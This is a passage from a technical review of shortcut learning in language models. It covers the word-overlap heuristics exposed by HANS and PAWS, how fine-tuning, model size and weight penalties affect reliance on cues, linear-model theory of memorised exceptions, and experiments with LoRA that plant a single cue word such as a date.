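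The overlap rule fails when word order changes the meaning. "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor". *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) reports 2,158 pairs in MNLI that support the rule and 261 that contradict it. A model that applied the rule to all of these pairs would get only 0.07% of the training set wrong.

Even the 261 exceptions are weak evidence against the rule. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in the premise "I don't care" and the hypothesis "I care". A model could learn a separate rule for negation and keep using overlap for everything else.

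To test for the shortcut, McCoy and colleagues built HANS, a set of 30,000 pairs generated from templates. Every hypothesis uses only words from its premise, but only half of the pairs are entailments. In some pairs, the hypothesis rearranges or selects words from the premise. In others, it is an unbroken stretch of the premise ("The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced") or a complete clause from it ("If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept").

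HANS treats contradiction and neutral as a single label, non-entailment, so a model that always answers "entailment" scores 50%, the same as one that guesses. Separate scores for the two labels distinguish these cases. Ravuru and Srivastava's BERT model scored about 52% on HANS but was right on only 9.5% of the non-entailment pairs in the lexical-overlap part. Accuracy on those pairs varied between runs, with a standard deviation of about 10 points.

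McCoy and colleagues found the same imbalance. BERT scored 84% on MNLI's own test set and was nearly always right on the entailments in HANS, but it did far worse than chance on the non-entailments. It scored 0% when the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". People recruited online averaged only 76% on HANS, but they did about equally well on both labels.

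McCoy and colleagues mainly blame the training data for BERT's poor results on HANS, since earlier work suggested that BERT could distinguish subjects from objects. When they added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to MNLI, increasing its size by about 8%, BERT did very well on HANS. Some of this improvement may have come from memorising the templates. When they left certain templates out of the added data, BERT did well on some of these but scored 0% on entailment pairs with passive sentences. The added data still contained non-entailment pairs with passive sentences, so BERT had probably learnt a new shortcut, linking passives with non-entailment.

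### The PAWS test for paraphrases

Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) applied the same idea to paraphrases in *PAWS*. The usual training set is Quora Question Pairs (QQP), about 364,000 pairs of questions from Quora, labelled by whether they mean the same thing. About 1,000 pairs contain exactly the same words, and 80% of these are paraphrases. The PAWS dataset contains many pairs with the same words but different meanings, such as "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?". Zhang and colleagues generated such pairs by swapping words, used a language model to keep the sentences natural, and had five people judge each pair.

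PAWS scores need a different baseline from HANS scores. Only 31% of the PAWS pairs made from Quora questions are paraphrases, so a model that always answers "paraphrase" scores about 31%, and one that always answers "not a paraphrase" scores about 69%. BERT fine-tuned on QQP scored 90.5% on QQP but 33.5% on PAWS, close to the score for always answering "paraphrase".

Adding about 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training data raised BERT's score on PAWS to 85.0% without lowering its score on QQP. A simple model that largely ignored word order improved only from 29% to 30%. Counterexamples can help only if the model can represent the difference they illustrate.

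### Pre-trained models and rare counterexamples

Tu and colleagues compared four pre-trained models with a BERT model that had no pre-training. They fine-tuned each for 20 epochs (passes through the training data), kept the version that did best on ordinary data, and averaged the results over five runs. They fine-tuned on MNLI for the MNLI and HANS tests, and on QQP for the QQP and PAWS tests. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

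| Model | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base, not pre-trained | 67.9 | 49.9 | 83.0 | 40.6 |
| BERT base | 84.5 | 62.5 | 90.8 | 36.1 |
| BERT large | 86.2 | 71.4 | 91.3 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa base | 87.4 | 74.1 | 91.5 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa large | 89.1 | 77.1 | 89.0 | 39.5 |

Pre-training raised accuracy on HANS by 13 to 27 points, and models with more parameters or more pre-training data gained more. On PAWS, the model without pre-training scored only 2 points below the best pre-trained model and more than 4 points above BERT base. BERT base's lower score does not establish that it relied more on overlap, because the model without pre-training made more mistakes on ordinary questions, and random mistakes would move its score on PAWS from 31% towards 50%.

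Tu and colleagues suspected that the gains on HANS came from the few counterexamples in the training data. They found 727 non-entailment pairs in MNLI (0.19% of the dataset) in which every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. McCoy and colleagues had counted 261, apparently by a stricter definition. QQP had 247 non-paraphrase pairs (0.07%) with exactly the same words.

They then ranked MNLI's non-entailment pairs by the share of hypothesis words that also occur in the premise and removed increasing numbers of them, starting with the highest overlap. Accuracy on HANS fell as they removed more. Once they had removed 6.4% of the data, most of the pre-trained models scored about 50%, no better than models without pre-training. RoBERTa large was slightly more robust. Removing the same number of random examples did not change accuracy on HANS, so the smaller training set did not cause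 the drop.

This supports Tu and colleagues' view that pre-training does not help with patterns absent from the fine-tuning data, though the experiment does not isolate the 727 clearest counterexamples. It removed 6.4% of MNLI, or about 25,000 pairs, most of which have only partial overlap. The removal also made overlap a better predictor of entailment in the remaining data, so the models had fewer exceptions to learn from and a stronger cue.

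In a second experiment, which removed far fewer examples, Tu and colleagues trained BERT base on QQP together with several inference datasets. This raised its accuracy on PAWS from 36.1% to 45.9%. Removing 228 counterexamples from QQP lowered the accuracy to 38.2%, but removing 228 random examples lowered it only to 44.3%. Most of the benefit of the additional datasets therefore depended on those counterexamples, which make up 0.06% of QQP. Even 45.9% is well below what a model would score by always answering "not a paraphrase".

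### Counterexamples take longer to learn

BERT's accuracy on ordinary MNLI examples levelled off after about three epochs, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until around the tenth. The error on MNLI's high-overlap counterexamples took more than 15 epochs to approach zero. A developer who stops training when accuracy on ordinary examples levels off may therefore stop before the model has learnt the counterexamples.

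In *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022) measured this change on the lexical-overlap part of HANS for models trained on all of MNLI. The table shows the median accuracy of six runs, in per cent.

| Model | Epochs | MNLI | HANS entailments | HANS non-entailments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 1 | 83.8 | 97.3 | 3.6 |
| BERT base | 6 | 84.5 | 62.0 | 43.5 |
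| RoBERTa base | 1 | 85.9 | 99.4 | 9.7 |
| RoBERTa base | 6 | 87.1 | 98.0 | 76.8 |

Bandel and colleagues measure reliance on overlap as the gap between the last two columns. By this measure both models improved greatly. RoBERTa came to reject most false entailments while still accepting the true ones. BERT's gap shrank from 94 points to 19, but largely because it began to reject true entailments. Its average over the two labels rose only from about 50% to 53%, so it was little better at judging whether the premise implies the hypothesis.

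Longer training does not guarantee that a model will learn a general rule from the exceptions, since an overparameterised model can also memorise them one by one. Some patterns need many more examples than others. When Tu and colleagues fine-tuned models directly on about 12,000 examples from each test, accuracy quickly reached 100% on HANS but rose slowly on PAWS, to around 90%. HANS pairs follow a few templates and their sentences average 9 words, compared with 21 in PAWS. The models made more mistakes on longer and more complex PAWS sentences.

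### The expected number in a small dataset

If a small dataset were a random sample of n pairs from MNLI, the expected number of the clearest counterexamples would be

n × 727 / 393,000 ≈ 0.00185n

A sample of 1,000 pairs would contain about two counterexamples on average, and none about 16% of the time. A sample of 100 would contain none about 83% of the time. With the stricter count of 261, even a sample of 1,000 would contain none about half the time.

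This is an inference from a large-data experiment, since Tu and colleagues did not train on samples this small. A smaller sample contains fewer exceptions to learn from, but the expected ratio of supporting to contradicting pairs stays the same, so the shortcut would be about as accurate as in the large dataset. The shortage is less severe if pairs with partial overlap also help, because the 6.4% of pairs that Tu and colleagues removed corresponds to 64 in every 1,000.

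### Few-shot fine-tuning of RoBERTa

Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*, tested small datasets directly. They rewrote each pair as the premise, a blank and then the hypothesis. RoBERTa large had to fill the blank with "yes" (entailment), "maybe" (neutral) or "no" (contradiction). Because this resembles its pre-training, RoBERTa could attempt the task before any fine-tuning, which gave the researchers a baseline.

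They fine-tuned it on 16, 32, 64, 128, 256 or 512 examples per label (48 to 1,536 MNLI pairs in total), drawing five random samples of each size. They did the same with QQP and with SNLI, the inference dataset based on photo captions. For SNLI they used the Scramble Test, which has pairs such as "The woman is more cheerful than the man" and "The man is more cheerful than the woman".

The table shows results before fine-tuning and median results after fine-tuning on 512 examples per label. The last column shows results when fine-tuning includes a penalty for moving the weights away from their pre-trained values. Scores for the models trained on QQP are F1, which combines false alarms and misses. The other scores are accuracy in per cent.

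| Training data | Test | Before | After | After, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | MNLI | 51.1 | 84.3 | 82.7 |
| MNLI | HANS | 62.6 | 54.8 | 60.2 |
| SNLI | SNLI | 49.7 | 88.1 | 87.6 |
| SNLI | Scramble Test | 64.7 | 50.1 | 55.4 |
| QQP | QQP | 35.4 | 82.1 | 81.5 |
| QQP | PAWS | 51.8 | 29.6 | 37.1 |

Fine-tuning greatly improved performance on ordinary examples but made it worse on all three tests of word overlap. Performance on HANS fell by only 8 points overall, but in the lexical-overlap part RoBERTa began to label nearly every pair an entailment, so its accuracy rose to 100% on entailments and dropped below 10% on non-entailments.

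Accuracy on HANS fell gradually as the number of training examples grew. More examples also mean more updates to the weights, so Utama and colleagues tried to separate the two effects. They trained on 32 examples per label until the number of updates matched one epoch on 512 per label. Accuracy on HANS was still higher with the smaller set, which suggests that the additional examples did more harm than the additional updates. They attribute this to the larger sample containing more pairs that support the shortcut, with few or no exceptions. At MNLI's overall rate, the larger set's 1,536 pairs would include about three of the clearest counterexamples.

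Tu and colleagues' results suggest that the trend eventually reverses. In Utama and colleagues' study, RoBERTa large scored 62.6% on HANS with no fine-tuning and 54.8% after fine-tuning on 1,536 examples. In Tu and colleagues' study, it scored 77.1% after fine-tuning on all of MNLI. However, Tu and colleagues added a new classifier to RoBERTa, while Utama and colleagues got their scores by having it fill a blank. When Utama and colleagues used a classifier with 1,536 examples, accuracy on HANS was even lower, at 52.6%.

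Three smaller or less extensively pre-trained models also got worse on HANS with few-shot fine-tuning. BERT base, for example, fell from 55.9% to 50.1%. All these comparisons are between the same model before and after fine-tuning, so they show that fine-tuning increased the use of overlap, but not that pre-trained models rely on it more than simpler models would.

### Keeping the weights near their pre-trained values

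The penalty in the last column works by changing what the model minimises during training:

loss = α × (error on the examples) + (1 − α) × (λ/2) × Σ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ is a weight, θᵢ* is its pre-trained value, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Because α rises during training, training at first keeps the weights close to their pre-trained values and later puts more emphasis on fitting the examples.

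On HANS, the penalty recovered about 5 of the 8 points lost, and it lowered the MNLI score by less than 2 points. On the Scramble Test and PAWS, it recovered about a third of the loss. The benefit on HANS was greatest with medium-sized samples, such as 32 examples per label. This fits Chew and colleagues' finding that a similar penalty reduced reliance on planted words in product reviews.

Freezing part of the model was less reliable. With the lowest 18 layers frozen, RoBERTa scored 61.6% on HANS, but it was less accurate than with ordinary fine-tuning on both MNLI (76.5%) and the Scramble Test (45.3%).

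Utama and colleagues describe the problem as a form of catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses an earlier ability as it learns a new task. The penalty's success suggests that changes to the pre-trained weights caused at least part of the damage. But RoBERTa may have retained information about word order and stopped using it for the task, as McCoy and colleagues suspect of BERT.

### What a handful of examples teaches BERT

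Few-shot fine-tuning can also improve ordinary accuracy for poor reasons. In *Pathologies of Pre-trained Language Models in Few-shot Fine-tuning*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned the base versions of BERT and RoBERTa on up to 1% of several datasets. They estimated each word's contribution to a prediction by removing words in different combinations and measuring the effect. They then used local mutual information, the measure Murayama and colleagues applied to names in news, to find the influential words most associated with each predicted label.

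Before fine-tuning, BERT classified almost every film review as positive. This probably reveals little about its pre-training, because the classifier added to BERT was still untrained. After fine-tuning on nine reviews, it predicted both labels more evenly, and its accuracy rose from 50% to 60%. But its negative predictions depended mainly on common words unrelated to sentiment. Words such as "bad" and "good" became important only with more data. With 0.5% of the dataset, about 100 reviews, accuracy was 85%.

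On the inference task, BERT learnt patterns from a few hundred examples that were specific to the dataset. After fine-tuning on 0.05% of SNLI, about 275 pairs, it scored 63% on SNLI but 38% on MNLI, where guessing would score about 33%. After fine-tuning on 1%, about 5,500 pairs, it scored 80% on SNLI and 59% on MNLI.

Chen and colleagues also compared the words that influenced predictions with the words typical of each label in the training sample. With 0.5% or 1% of SNLI, the match was much closer for entailment than for the other two labels. They take this as support for the finding that models use word overlap to predict entailment. The evidence is indirect, because their measure does not record whether a word occurs in both sentences. A model that had properly learnt the task might also depend on words typical of the training data. The HANS results are much better evidence that models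 use overlap.

### Larger models and a sample of 1,000

Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) reached a more favourable conclusion about few-shot fine-tuning in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*. They fine-tuned OPT models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters on 2 to 128 examples from MNLI or the smaller inference dataset RTE, then tested them on the lexical-overlap part of HANS. The smallest models did poorly even with more training data, as Utama and colleagues had found. The larger ones often did as well on HANS as on ordinary examples, and improved with more data. Mosbach and colleagues attribute the disagreement to model size, since the model Utama and colleagues used, RoBERTa large, has only about 350 million parameters.

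Many of their best results came from saving each model at several points during training and keeping the version that scored highest on HANS itself. When they chose by ordinary accuracy instead, only the largest models did well. With 16 MNLI examples, the 13-billion-parameter model then averaged 11 points more on HANS than the smallest model, and the 30-billion-parameter model 7 points more. Results also varied widely between samples of training examples. A developer who knows about the shortcut could still use their method without much extra test data, because 50 test examples were enough to identify versions that would do well on the whole test.

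In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested larger models on almost exactly the case in the calculation above. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) with LoRA on 1,000 MNLI pairs, with contradiction and neutral merged into one label. Both models scored at least 92% on new MNLI pairs and over 99% on the entailments in HANS. On the HANS non-entailments, Llama scored 39.2% and Qwen 45.1%.

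These models are more than 20 times the size of RoBERTa large, so size alone does not remove the shortcut with only 1,000 examples. They did much better than BERT on the same kind of pair but still accepted more than half of the false entailments. Gao and colleagues do not report how the models did on HANS before fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much of the problem came from the 1,000 examples and how much was already there.

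Two other methods were meant to supply the missing information in words. In the first, every training example included an instruction not to rely on word overlap. This raised Llama's accuracy on non-entailments to 42.3% but lowered Qwen's to 43.4%. The second method trained the models to give the correct answer after this instruction and made that answer less likely after an instruction to use overlap. When tested with neither instruction, Llama scored 47.5% and Qwen 50.3%.

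## A linear model that shows why fitting every example can favour the shortcut

An overparameterised model can fit the counterexamples in its training data either by learning the core feature or by relying on the cue and memorising each counterexample separately. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) analysed a linear model in which memorising can take smaller weights than learning the core feature. They proved that when it does, training leads the model to rely on the cue.

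### How a linear model memorises an example

Each training example has a label y and a cue value a, both either +1 or −1. The two agree in most examples and disagree in the counterexamples. The classifier does not see y or a directly. Its input consists of:

- a core feature, equal to y plus random noise
- a cue feature, equal to a plus a smaller amount of random noise
- N noise features, which are random numbers unrelated to y or a.

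The noise features stand for whatever distinguishes one example from another, such as an odd turn of phrase in a review. The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to get a score. It predicts +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative.

The classifier memorises an example by adding a multiple of that example's noise vector to the weights. If N is much larger than the number of training examples, the noise vectors of any two examples are almost perpendicular, so this changes the example's score and hardly affects the others.

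Many different sets of weights then fit the whole training set. Logistic regression, a standard way to train such a classifier, approaches one of them if training continues long enough. Apart from its overall scale, it is the set with the smallest squared norm,

‖w‖² = w_core² + w_cue² + ‖w_noise‖²

among all those for which y × score is at least 1 on every training example. Memorising an example increases the last term, so the minimum-norm fit tends to memorise few examples.

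Sagawa and colleagues compare a classifier that uses only the cue with one that uses only the core feature:

cue only: ‖w‖² ≤ A + B × n_min / σ²

core feature only: ‖w‖² ≥ C × n / σ²

Here n_min is the number of counterexamples, n is the number of training examples, σ² is roughly the squared length of each noise vector, and A, B and C are constants. A classifier that uses only the cue has to memorise just the counterexamples, while one that uses only the core feature has to memorise a fixed share of all the examples, because noise makes some of them look as if they had the other label. If counterexamples are rare enough, the cue gives the smaller norm.

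Their main theorem also covers classifiers that use both features. With enough noise features, the minimum-norm classifier is wrong on at least two thirds of new examples in its worst group, where a group is a combination of label and cue value. The proof assumes that there are at least 100 counterexamples and that they make up no more than one in every 2,001 examples, so it applies only to datasets of more than 200,000 examples. For smaller datasets, the evidence comes from simulations.

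### A worked example

Suppose each of 100 items has a cue and a core feature, each with a value of +1 or −1. The cue points to the wrong label on five items. The core feature points to the wrong label on 15 others because the model detects it imperfectly. For instance, a review's verdict may depend on sarcasm that the model misses.

A weight of 1 on the cue fits the other 95 items and adds 1 to the squared norm. On the five exceptions, the cue moves the score one unit in the wrong direction, so the noise features must add two units in the right direction. If each noise vector has a squared length of 10, the smallest sufficient change is to add 0.2 times the item's noise vector to the weights (0.2 × 10 = 2). This adds 0.2² × 10 = 0.4 to the squared norm for each exception, for a total of 1 + 5 × 0.4 = 3. Using the core feature instead, which has 15 exceptions, gives 1 + 15 × 0.4 = 7.

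| Items | Exceptions to the cue | Exceptions to the core feature | Squared norm, cue only | Squared norm, core feature only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 15 | 3 | 7 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 1,500 | 201 | 601 |

The minimum-norm fit uses both features but gives the cue much more weight, about 0.67 against 0.27 for 100 items and 0.75 against 0.25 for 10,000. The memorised noise has almost no effect on a new item, so the prediction follows the cue whenever the two features disagree.

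On an ordinary test with new items from the same source, this classifier would be right 95% of the time, compared with 85% for a classifier that used only the core feature, but it would be wrong on every counterexample. It would also show amplification in rates, because the label matches the cue in 95% of the items and its predictions match the cue in 100%.

### What depends on the size of the dataset

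In this example, the proportions alone determine which feature gives the smaller norm. The cue fails less often than the core feature, so relying on it requires less memorisation whether there are 100 items or 10,000.

The number of exceptions grows with the dataset, and a model may not be able to memorise them all. A linear classifier with 1,000 noise features can fit almost any labelling of 100 items, but usually not of 10,000, so a model of a given size is more likely to be overparameterised on a small dataset. When the classifier cannot fit every example, relying on the core feature produces the lower total error if the training procedure gives enough weight to errors on counterexamples.

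Chance also skews small samples more, so a cue that fails 5% of the time may fail on only two or three of 100 items.

The argument applies best to cues found in most examples. A name that occurs in only five of 100 reviews can reduce the number of reviews the model must memorise by at most five. The name cannot replace the core feature, although it may still affect predictions for reviews that contain it.

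### Why discarding data helped and reweighting did not

Sagawa and colleagues tested these ideas on two image datasets. In CelebA, the task is to tell whether a celebrity is blond, and the cue is gender, since only about 1% of the training photographs show blond men. In Waterbirds, the task is to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds, and the cue is whether the background is water or land. They also simulated 3,000 examples, 10% of them counterexamples.

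The models differed in size and were all trained with reweighting, which weights the error on each example so that every group has the same total weight. The table shows their test error, in per cent, on the group where it was highest. The small models were the best of those that could not fit every training example, and the large models could fit them all.

| Data | Small model | Large models |
|---|---|---|
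| CelebA | 25.6 | over 60 |
| Waterbirds | 26.6 | 42.4 at best |
| Simulation | 28.5 | about 55 |

Larger models had lower average error on all three. In the simulation, their disadvantage in the worst group disappeared when the researchers replaced the cue with noise, made the groups equal in size, or made the cue noisy enough compared with the core feature.

Without reweighting, worst-group error was high for models of every size. The experiments therefore show that large models lose the benefit of reweighting, but not that a larger model always relies more on a cue.

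The linear model shows why reweighting fails. Reweighting makes errors on counterexamples count more in the training loss, but once a model can fit every example, the minimum-norm solution is the same whatever the weights.

Discarding examples does change the solution. Sagawa and colleagues cut every group to the size of the smallest, which left 3.4% of CelebA and 4.6% of Waterbirds. A large model trained on the remaining CelebA images had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the small model trained on the full dataset with reweighting. Their average errors were about the same (11.1% and 11.3%).

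In the worked example, a developer could keep the five exceptions to the cue and a random five of the other 95 items. The cue would then be wrong on half of the ten items, while the core feature would be wrong on about one. But ten items are very few to learn a task from, whereas the same method would leave 1,000 items from a dataset of 10,000. Discarding data is therefore much less practical for a small dataset, even with the same proportions.

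The developer also has to know what the cue is. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) tried discarding examples only until the labels were balanced, which does not require knowing the cue. This helped on CelebA, where the rare blond men belong to the smaller class, so none of them were discarded. It hurt on Waterbirds because it removed many of the few landbirds photographed over water.

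### How memorised exceptions weaken the pressure to learn

In Sagawa and colleagues' model, the core feature is noisier than the cue. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model can also come to rely on a shortcut when the core feature is accurate but slower to learn. In the paper's simulation, the cue agrees with the label in 90% of training examples, and its values are multiplied by five, so a small change in its weight has a large effect on the model's output.

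The model learns the cue first and soon fits the majority. If the examples have no noise features, the model keeps misclassifying the counterexamples until it increases the weight on the core feature, and it then does well on new counterexamples too. If the examples have noise features, the model uses them to memorise the counterexamples and learns much less of the core feature.

The standard training error explains this, because an example's pull on the model's score for the correct label is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that label. A counterexample with p = 0.5 has a pull of 0.5. Once the model has memorised it and p has reached 0.99, the pull is only 0.01, even if the model has not learnt the core feature. Bayat and colleagues prove that in a linear model with noise features, the probability that the prediction for a new example follows the cue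 approaches 1 as the training set grows without limit.

They measure how far a trained model has memorised example i by

memorisation(i) = p(yᵢ | xᵢ, trained with i) − p(yᵢ | xᵢ, trained without i)

Each term is the probability that a model gives the correct label yᵢ for input xᵢ. The first is for a model trained on all the examples, and the second is for a model trained on all except i. A large difference means that the model fits the example mainly because the example was in its training data. On Waterbirds, estimated scores were higher for counterexamples than for other images.

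Bayat and colleagues also developed a training method to counter this. If a model that was not trained on an example would probably misclassify it, the method lowers the score of the correct label during training, so the example influences the model for longer. On MNLI, with negation as the cue, worst-group accuracy rose from 67.9% to 74.6%, while average accuracy fell from 82.4% to 79.4%.

This fits their explanation but is not a strong test of it. A method that simply gives more weight to poorly predicted examples reached 73.4% in the same comparison. Bayat and colleagues also used group labels in the validation data to decide when to stop training. On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments, their method raised worst-group accuracy from 69.5% to 74.0% with these labels, but only from 67.2% to 68.1% without them.

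### Memorising a feature unrelated to the label

A model can also link an irrelevant feature to a label after seeing the two together only once. Bombari and Mondelli (2024) studied this in *How Spurious Features Are Memorized*. In their model, each example has a core part, which determines the label, and an irrelevant part, which is independent of it. After training, they replace the core part with an unrelated one and measure how far the output still reflects the original label. Their main result is a limit on this covariance:

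Cov(output, label) ≤ γ × √R × √Var(label)

R is the average squared error on new examples, and Var(label) is the variance of the labels. The remaining term, γ, measures how similar the original and altered examples are in the features the model computes from them. γ is larger when the irrelevant part makes up more of the input, and it depends on the type of network. Bombari and Mondelli prove that γ is greater than zero for two simplified kinds of neural network.

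The effect of a single example follows a simpler formula:

change in output = γ × (label − prediction without the example)

Suppose a review that contains an unusual name has a label of 1, and a model trained without this review would give it a score of 0.2. If γ is 0.3, training on the review raises the output for another text containing the name by 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. If the model would already give the review a score of 0.9, the increase is only 0.03. A model that is already good at the task therefore learns less from an accidental name.

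This puts small datasets at a disadvantage whatever their proportion of counterexamples. With fewer examples, a model usually makes larger errors on new ones, so it can memorise more irrelevant detail. Bombari and Mondelli observed this in networks trained on images with a border of random noise. As the training set grew, test accuracy rose and the networks became worse at predicting a training image's label from its border alone.

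### When training on two groups together widens the error gap

Subramonian and colleagues also analyse a linear model, but they study the gap in error between two groups rather than reliance on a cue. Their measure of amplification is

ADD = |R₂(joint) − R₁(joint)| / |R₂(separate) − R₁(separate)|

R₁ and R₂ are the expected errors on new examples from each group, for either one joint model or two separate ones. A value above 1 means joint training widens the gap between the two errors.

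They calculated this ratio for ridge regression, a form of linear regression with a penalty on large weights. When there were more features than training examples, the ratio was above 1 for strongly overparameterised models, and the effect was greatest when the number of features was close to the number of examples. In a setting with fewer features than examples, a strong penalty or short training kept the ratio near 1. With a weaker penalty or longer training, it generally rose above 1 for overparameterised models and fell below 1 for smaller ones.

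Joint training can also narrow the gap in a large network. Subramonian and colleagues randomly coloured images of handwritten digits red or green, then mislabelled 5% of the red digits and 25% of the green ones. Networks trained separately on each colour had very different errors, but a network trained on both had similar errors on each, because the cleaner red examples helped it classify the green ones.

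### From the linear model to fine-tuning

Fine-tuning differs from the linear model because it begins with features learnt in pre-training. Bombari and Mondelli give a formula for the effect of the starting point in linear regression, where gradient descent ends at the closest solution that fits every example:

θ* = θ₀ + Φ⁺(G − f(θ₀))

Here θ₀ is the starting weights, G is the training labels and f(θ₀) is the starting model's outputs for the training examples. Φ⁺ converts the starting model's errors into the smallest change in the weights that removes them. In logistic regression, the starting weights stop influencing the solution only after very long training.

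Suppose fine-tuning also makes the smallest change that fits every item, and pre-training has given the core feature a weight of 1 and the cue a weight of 0. In the worked example with 100 items, keeping the core feature means memorising 15 exceptions, which gives a squared change of 15 × 0.4 = 6. Switching to the cue means changing two weights by 1 each and memorising five exceptions, which gives a squared change of 2 + 5 × 0.4 = 4, so the cue still requires the smaller change.

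With 20 items in the same proportions, keeping the core feature requires a change of 1.2, and switching to the shortcut requires 2.4. The two changes are equal at 50 items. In this example, a good starting point keeps the model from switching only while the dataset is small.

Utama and colleagues found a similar pattern in RoBERTa, whose accuracy on HANS fell as the number of fine-tuning examples grew. The calculation does not explain why RoBERTa did much better on HANS after Tu and colleagues fine-tuned it on all of MNLI. One possibility is that a large dataset makes the core feature easier to read. If the core feature failed on three items in 100 instead of 15, keeping it would require a smaller change than keeping the shortcut at any dataset size.

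The linear model also assumes that training continues until the model fits every example. LaBonte and colleagues trained BERT for longer than usual, but it never reached 100% accuracy on MNLI's training examples. Developers often stop training much earlier. *TRAP* (2026) found that small language models first learn what their training examples have in common and later fit what is specific to each. On the easiest version of its task, the model with the best validation score had memorised almost nothing.

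Stopping early can therefore prevent memorisation but leave a model relying on the cue, as RoBERTa did on HANS after one epoch in Bandel and colleagues' experiments. Memorising individual MNLI counterexamples would not have helped with new sentences, so RoBERTa must have learnt something more general from them during longer training. This resembles Bayat and colleagues' simulation without noise features.

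BERT's behaviour on CivilComments fits the memorisation account better. LaBonte and colleagues balanced the labels by giving the rarer one more weight or by showing BERT examples of it more often. During long training, worst-group accuracy collapsed until it was no better than without balancing. They attribute this to overfitting on a small group of repeated or heavily weighted examples. Well-timed early stopping appeared to reduce the problem.

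The harm from larger models does not carry over to ordinary fine-tuning. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) found that, without reweighting, larger pre-trained versions of BERT did better on MNLI's worst group. This is compatible with Sagawa and colleagues' results, which concern larger models losing the benefit of reweighting, a benefit that ordinary training never provides.

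### Where networks store the exceptions

The linear model stores exceptions in weights that have little effect on other examples. Two studies from 2025 looked for something similar in neural networks by switching off a few units at a time.

*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with ResNet-50, a standard image network, trained on Waterbirds. For each group, the researchers found the units whose weights most affected the training error, then switched off one to three of them. Training accuracy changed by up to 12 percentage points for groups of counterexamples, but by about 2 points for the other groups. Test accuracy on counterexamples stayed relatively stable, which suggests that these units mainly helped the network fit particular training images.

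The influential units were spread over several early layers rather than concentrated near the output. However, the network was far from memorising all the counterexamples. Its training accuracy was 48% on landbirds over water and 70% on waterbirds over land, each about 12 points above its test accuracy. The experiment therefore shows where some memorisation happens in a network that still gets many counterexamples wrong, which is not the situation in Sagawa and colleagues' theorem.

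In *FairDropout*, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2025) used CelebA to search for the smallest set of units that would reverse the prediction for one image while preserving those for others. Photographs of blond men needed fewer units than those from other groups. Switching off the units for one blond man at a time improved worst-group test accuracy in about 75% of cases, so at least some of the detail stored in those units was harmful.

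They then trained a network in which some units were available to every image and others only to particular images. Worst-group accuracy levelled off at about 45% with all the units switched on, and was about 80% with the image-specific units switched off.

There is much less evidence for language models. The study by You et al. covered only images. Nanfack and Belilovsky applied their training method to BERT on MNLI, and worst-group accuracy rose from 66.4% to 70.3%, with a standard deviation of more than 2 points for each figure. But they added the example-specific units themselves, near BERT's output, so the result does not show where BERT would normally store its exceptions.

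## A single word tied to a label in large language models

Fine-tuning every weight of a model with billions of parameters takes a lot of computing resources, so many developers use LoRA instead. LoRA restricts how fine-tuning can change the model, which leaves less capacity to memorise exceptions. But a link between one word and a label takes so little capacity that LoRA can still store it easily.

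### How LoRA changes a model

Most of a language model's parameters are in large grids of numbers called weight matrices. A weight matrix W turns an input vector x into an output vector Wx. Full fine-tuning can change every number in W, while LoRA works as follows:

1. Freeze W.
2. Add two thin matrices, A with r rows and B with r columns, where r is the rank. One of them starts at zero, so the model's behaviour is unchanged at first.
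3. Train only A and B on the labelled examples.
4. Add their product to the original matrix: W′ = W + BA.

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million numbers. Together, A and B have 8,192 at rank 1 and 524,288 at rank 64, which is about 3% as many as the original matrix has.

At rank 1, A is a single row a and B is a single column b, so the output becomes

W′x = Wx + b(a·x)

The number a·x measures how far the input points in one direction, and the update adds b multiplied by that number to the output. A rank-1 update therefore works like a single detector, and a rank-64 update like 64 of them. Developers usually apply LoRA to many matrices, so even at rank 1 the model as a whole can learn more than one pattern.

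### One date in each review

In *LoRA Users Beware*, Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025) planted cues in four datasets: film reviews, financial texts, common-sense questions and the biographies that De-Arteaga and colleagues collected. They inserted dates, country names or HTML tags (formatting codes from web pages) into training examples of one class only, and used LoRA to fine-tune models with 22 million to 8 billion parameters.

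In one experiment, every training review in one class contained a single date, and no review in the other class did. The researchers fine-tuned a model at rank 64, then tested it on 25,000 reviews, all with a date added. The table shows how many reviews the model assigned to each class.

| Training data | Predicted negative | Predicted positive |
|---|---|---|
| No dates added | 14,003 | 10,997 |
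| A date in every negative review | 24,686 | 314 |
| A date in every positive review | 512 | 24,488 |

Half of the test reviews are positive, so a model that gives nearly all of them the same label is right only about half the time. This shows that one date can outweigh everything else in a review. It is not amplification in rates, because the date already predicted the label perfectly in the training data.

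The result is weak evidence about small datasets, since the film-review training set has 25,000 examples and even the smallest of the four datasets has about 4,550. The cue is also artificial. Mateos Salles and colleagues checked the original datasets and found that hardly any word comes close to determining the label by itself. However, they left out words that appear in fewer than 50 examples, which are the ones most likely to predict a label perfectly by chance.

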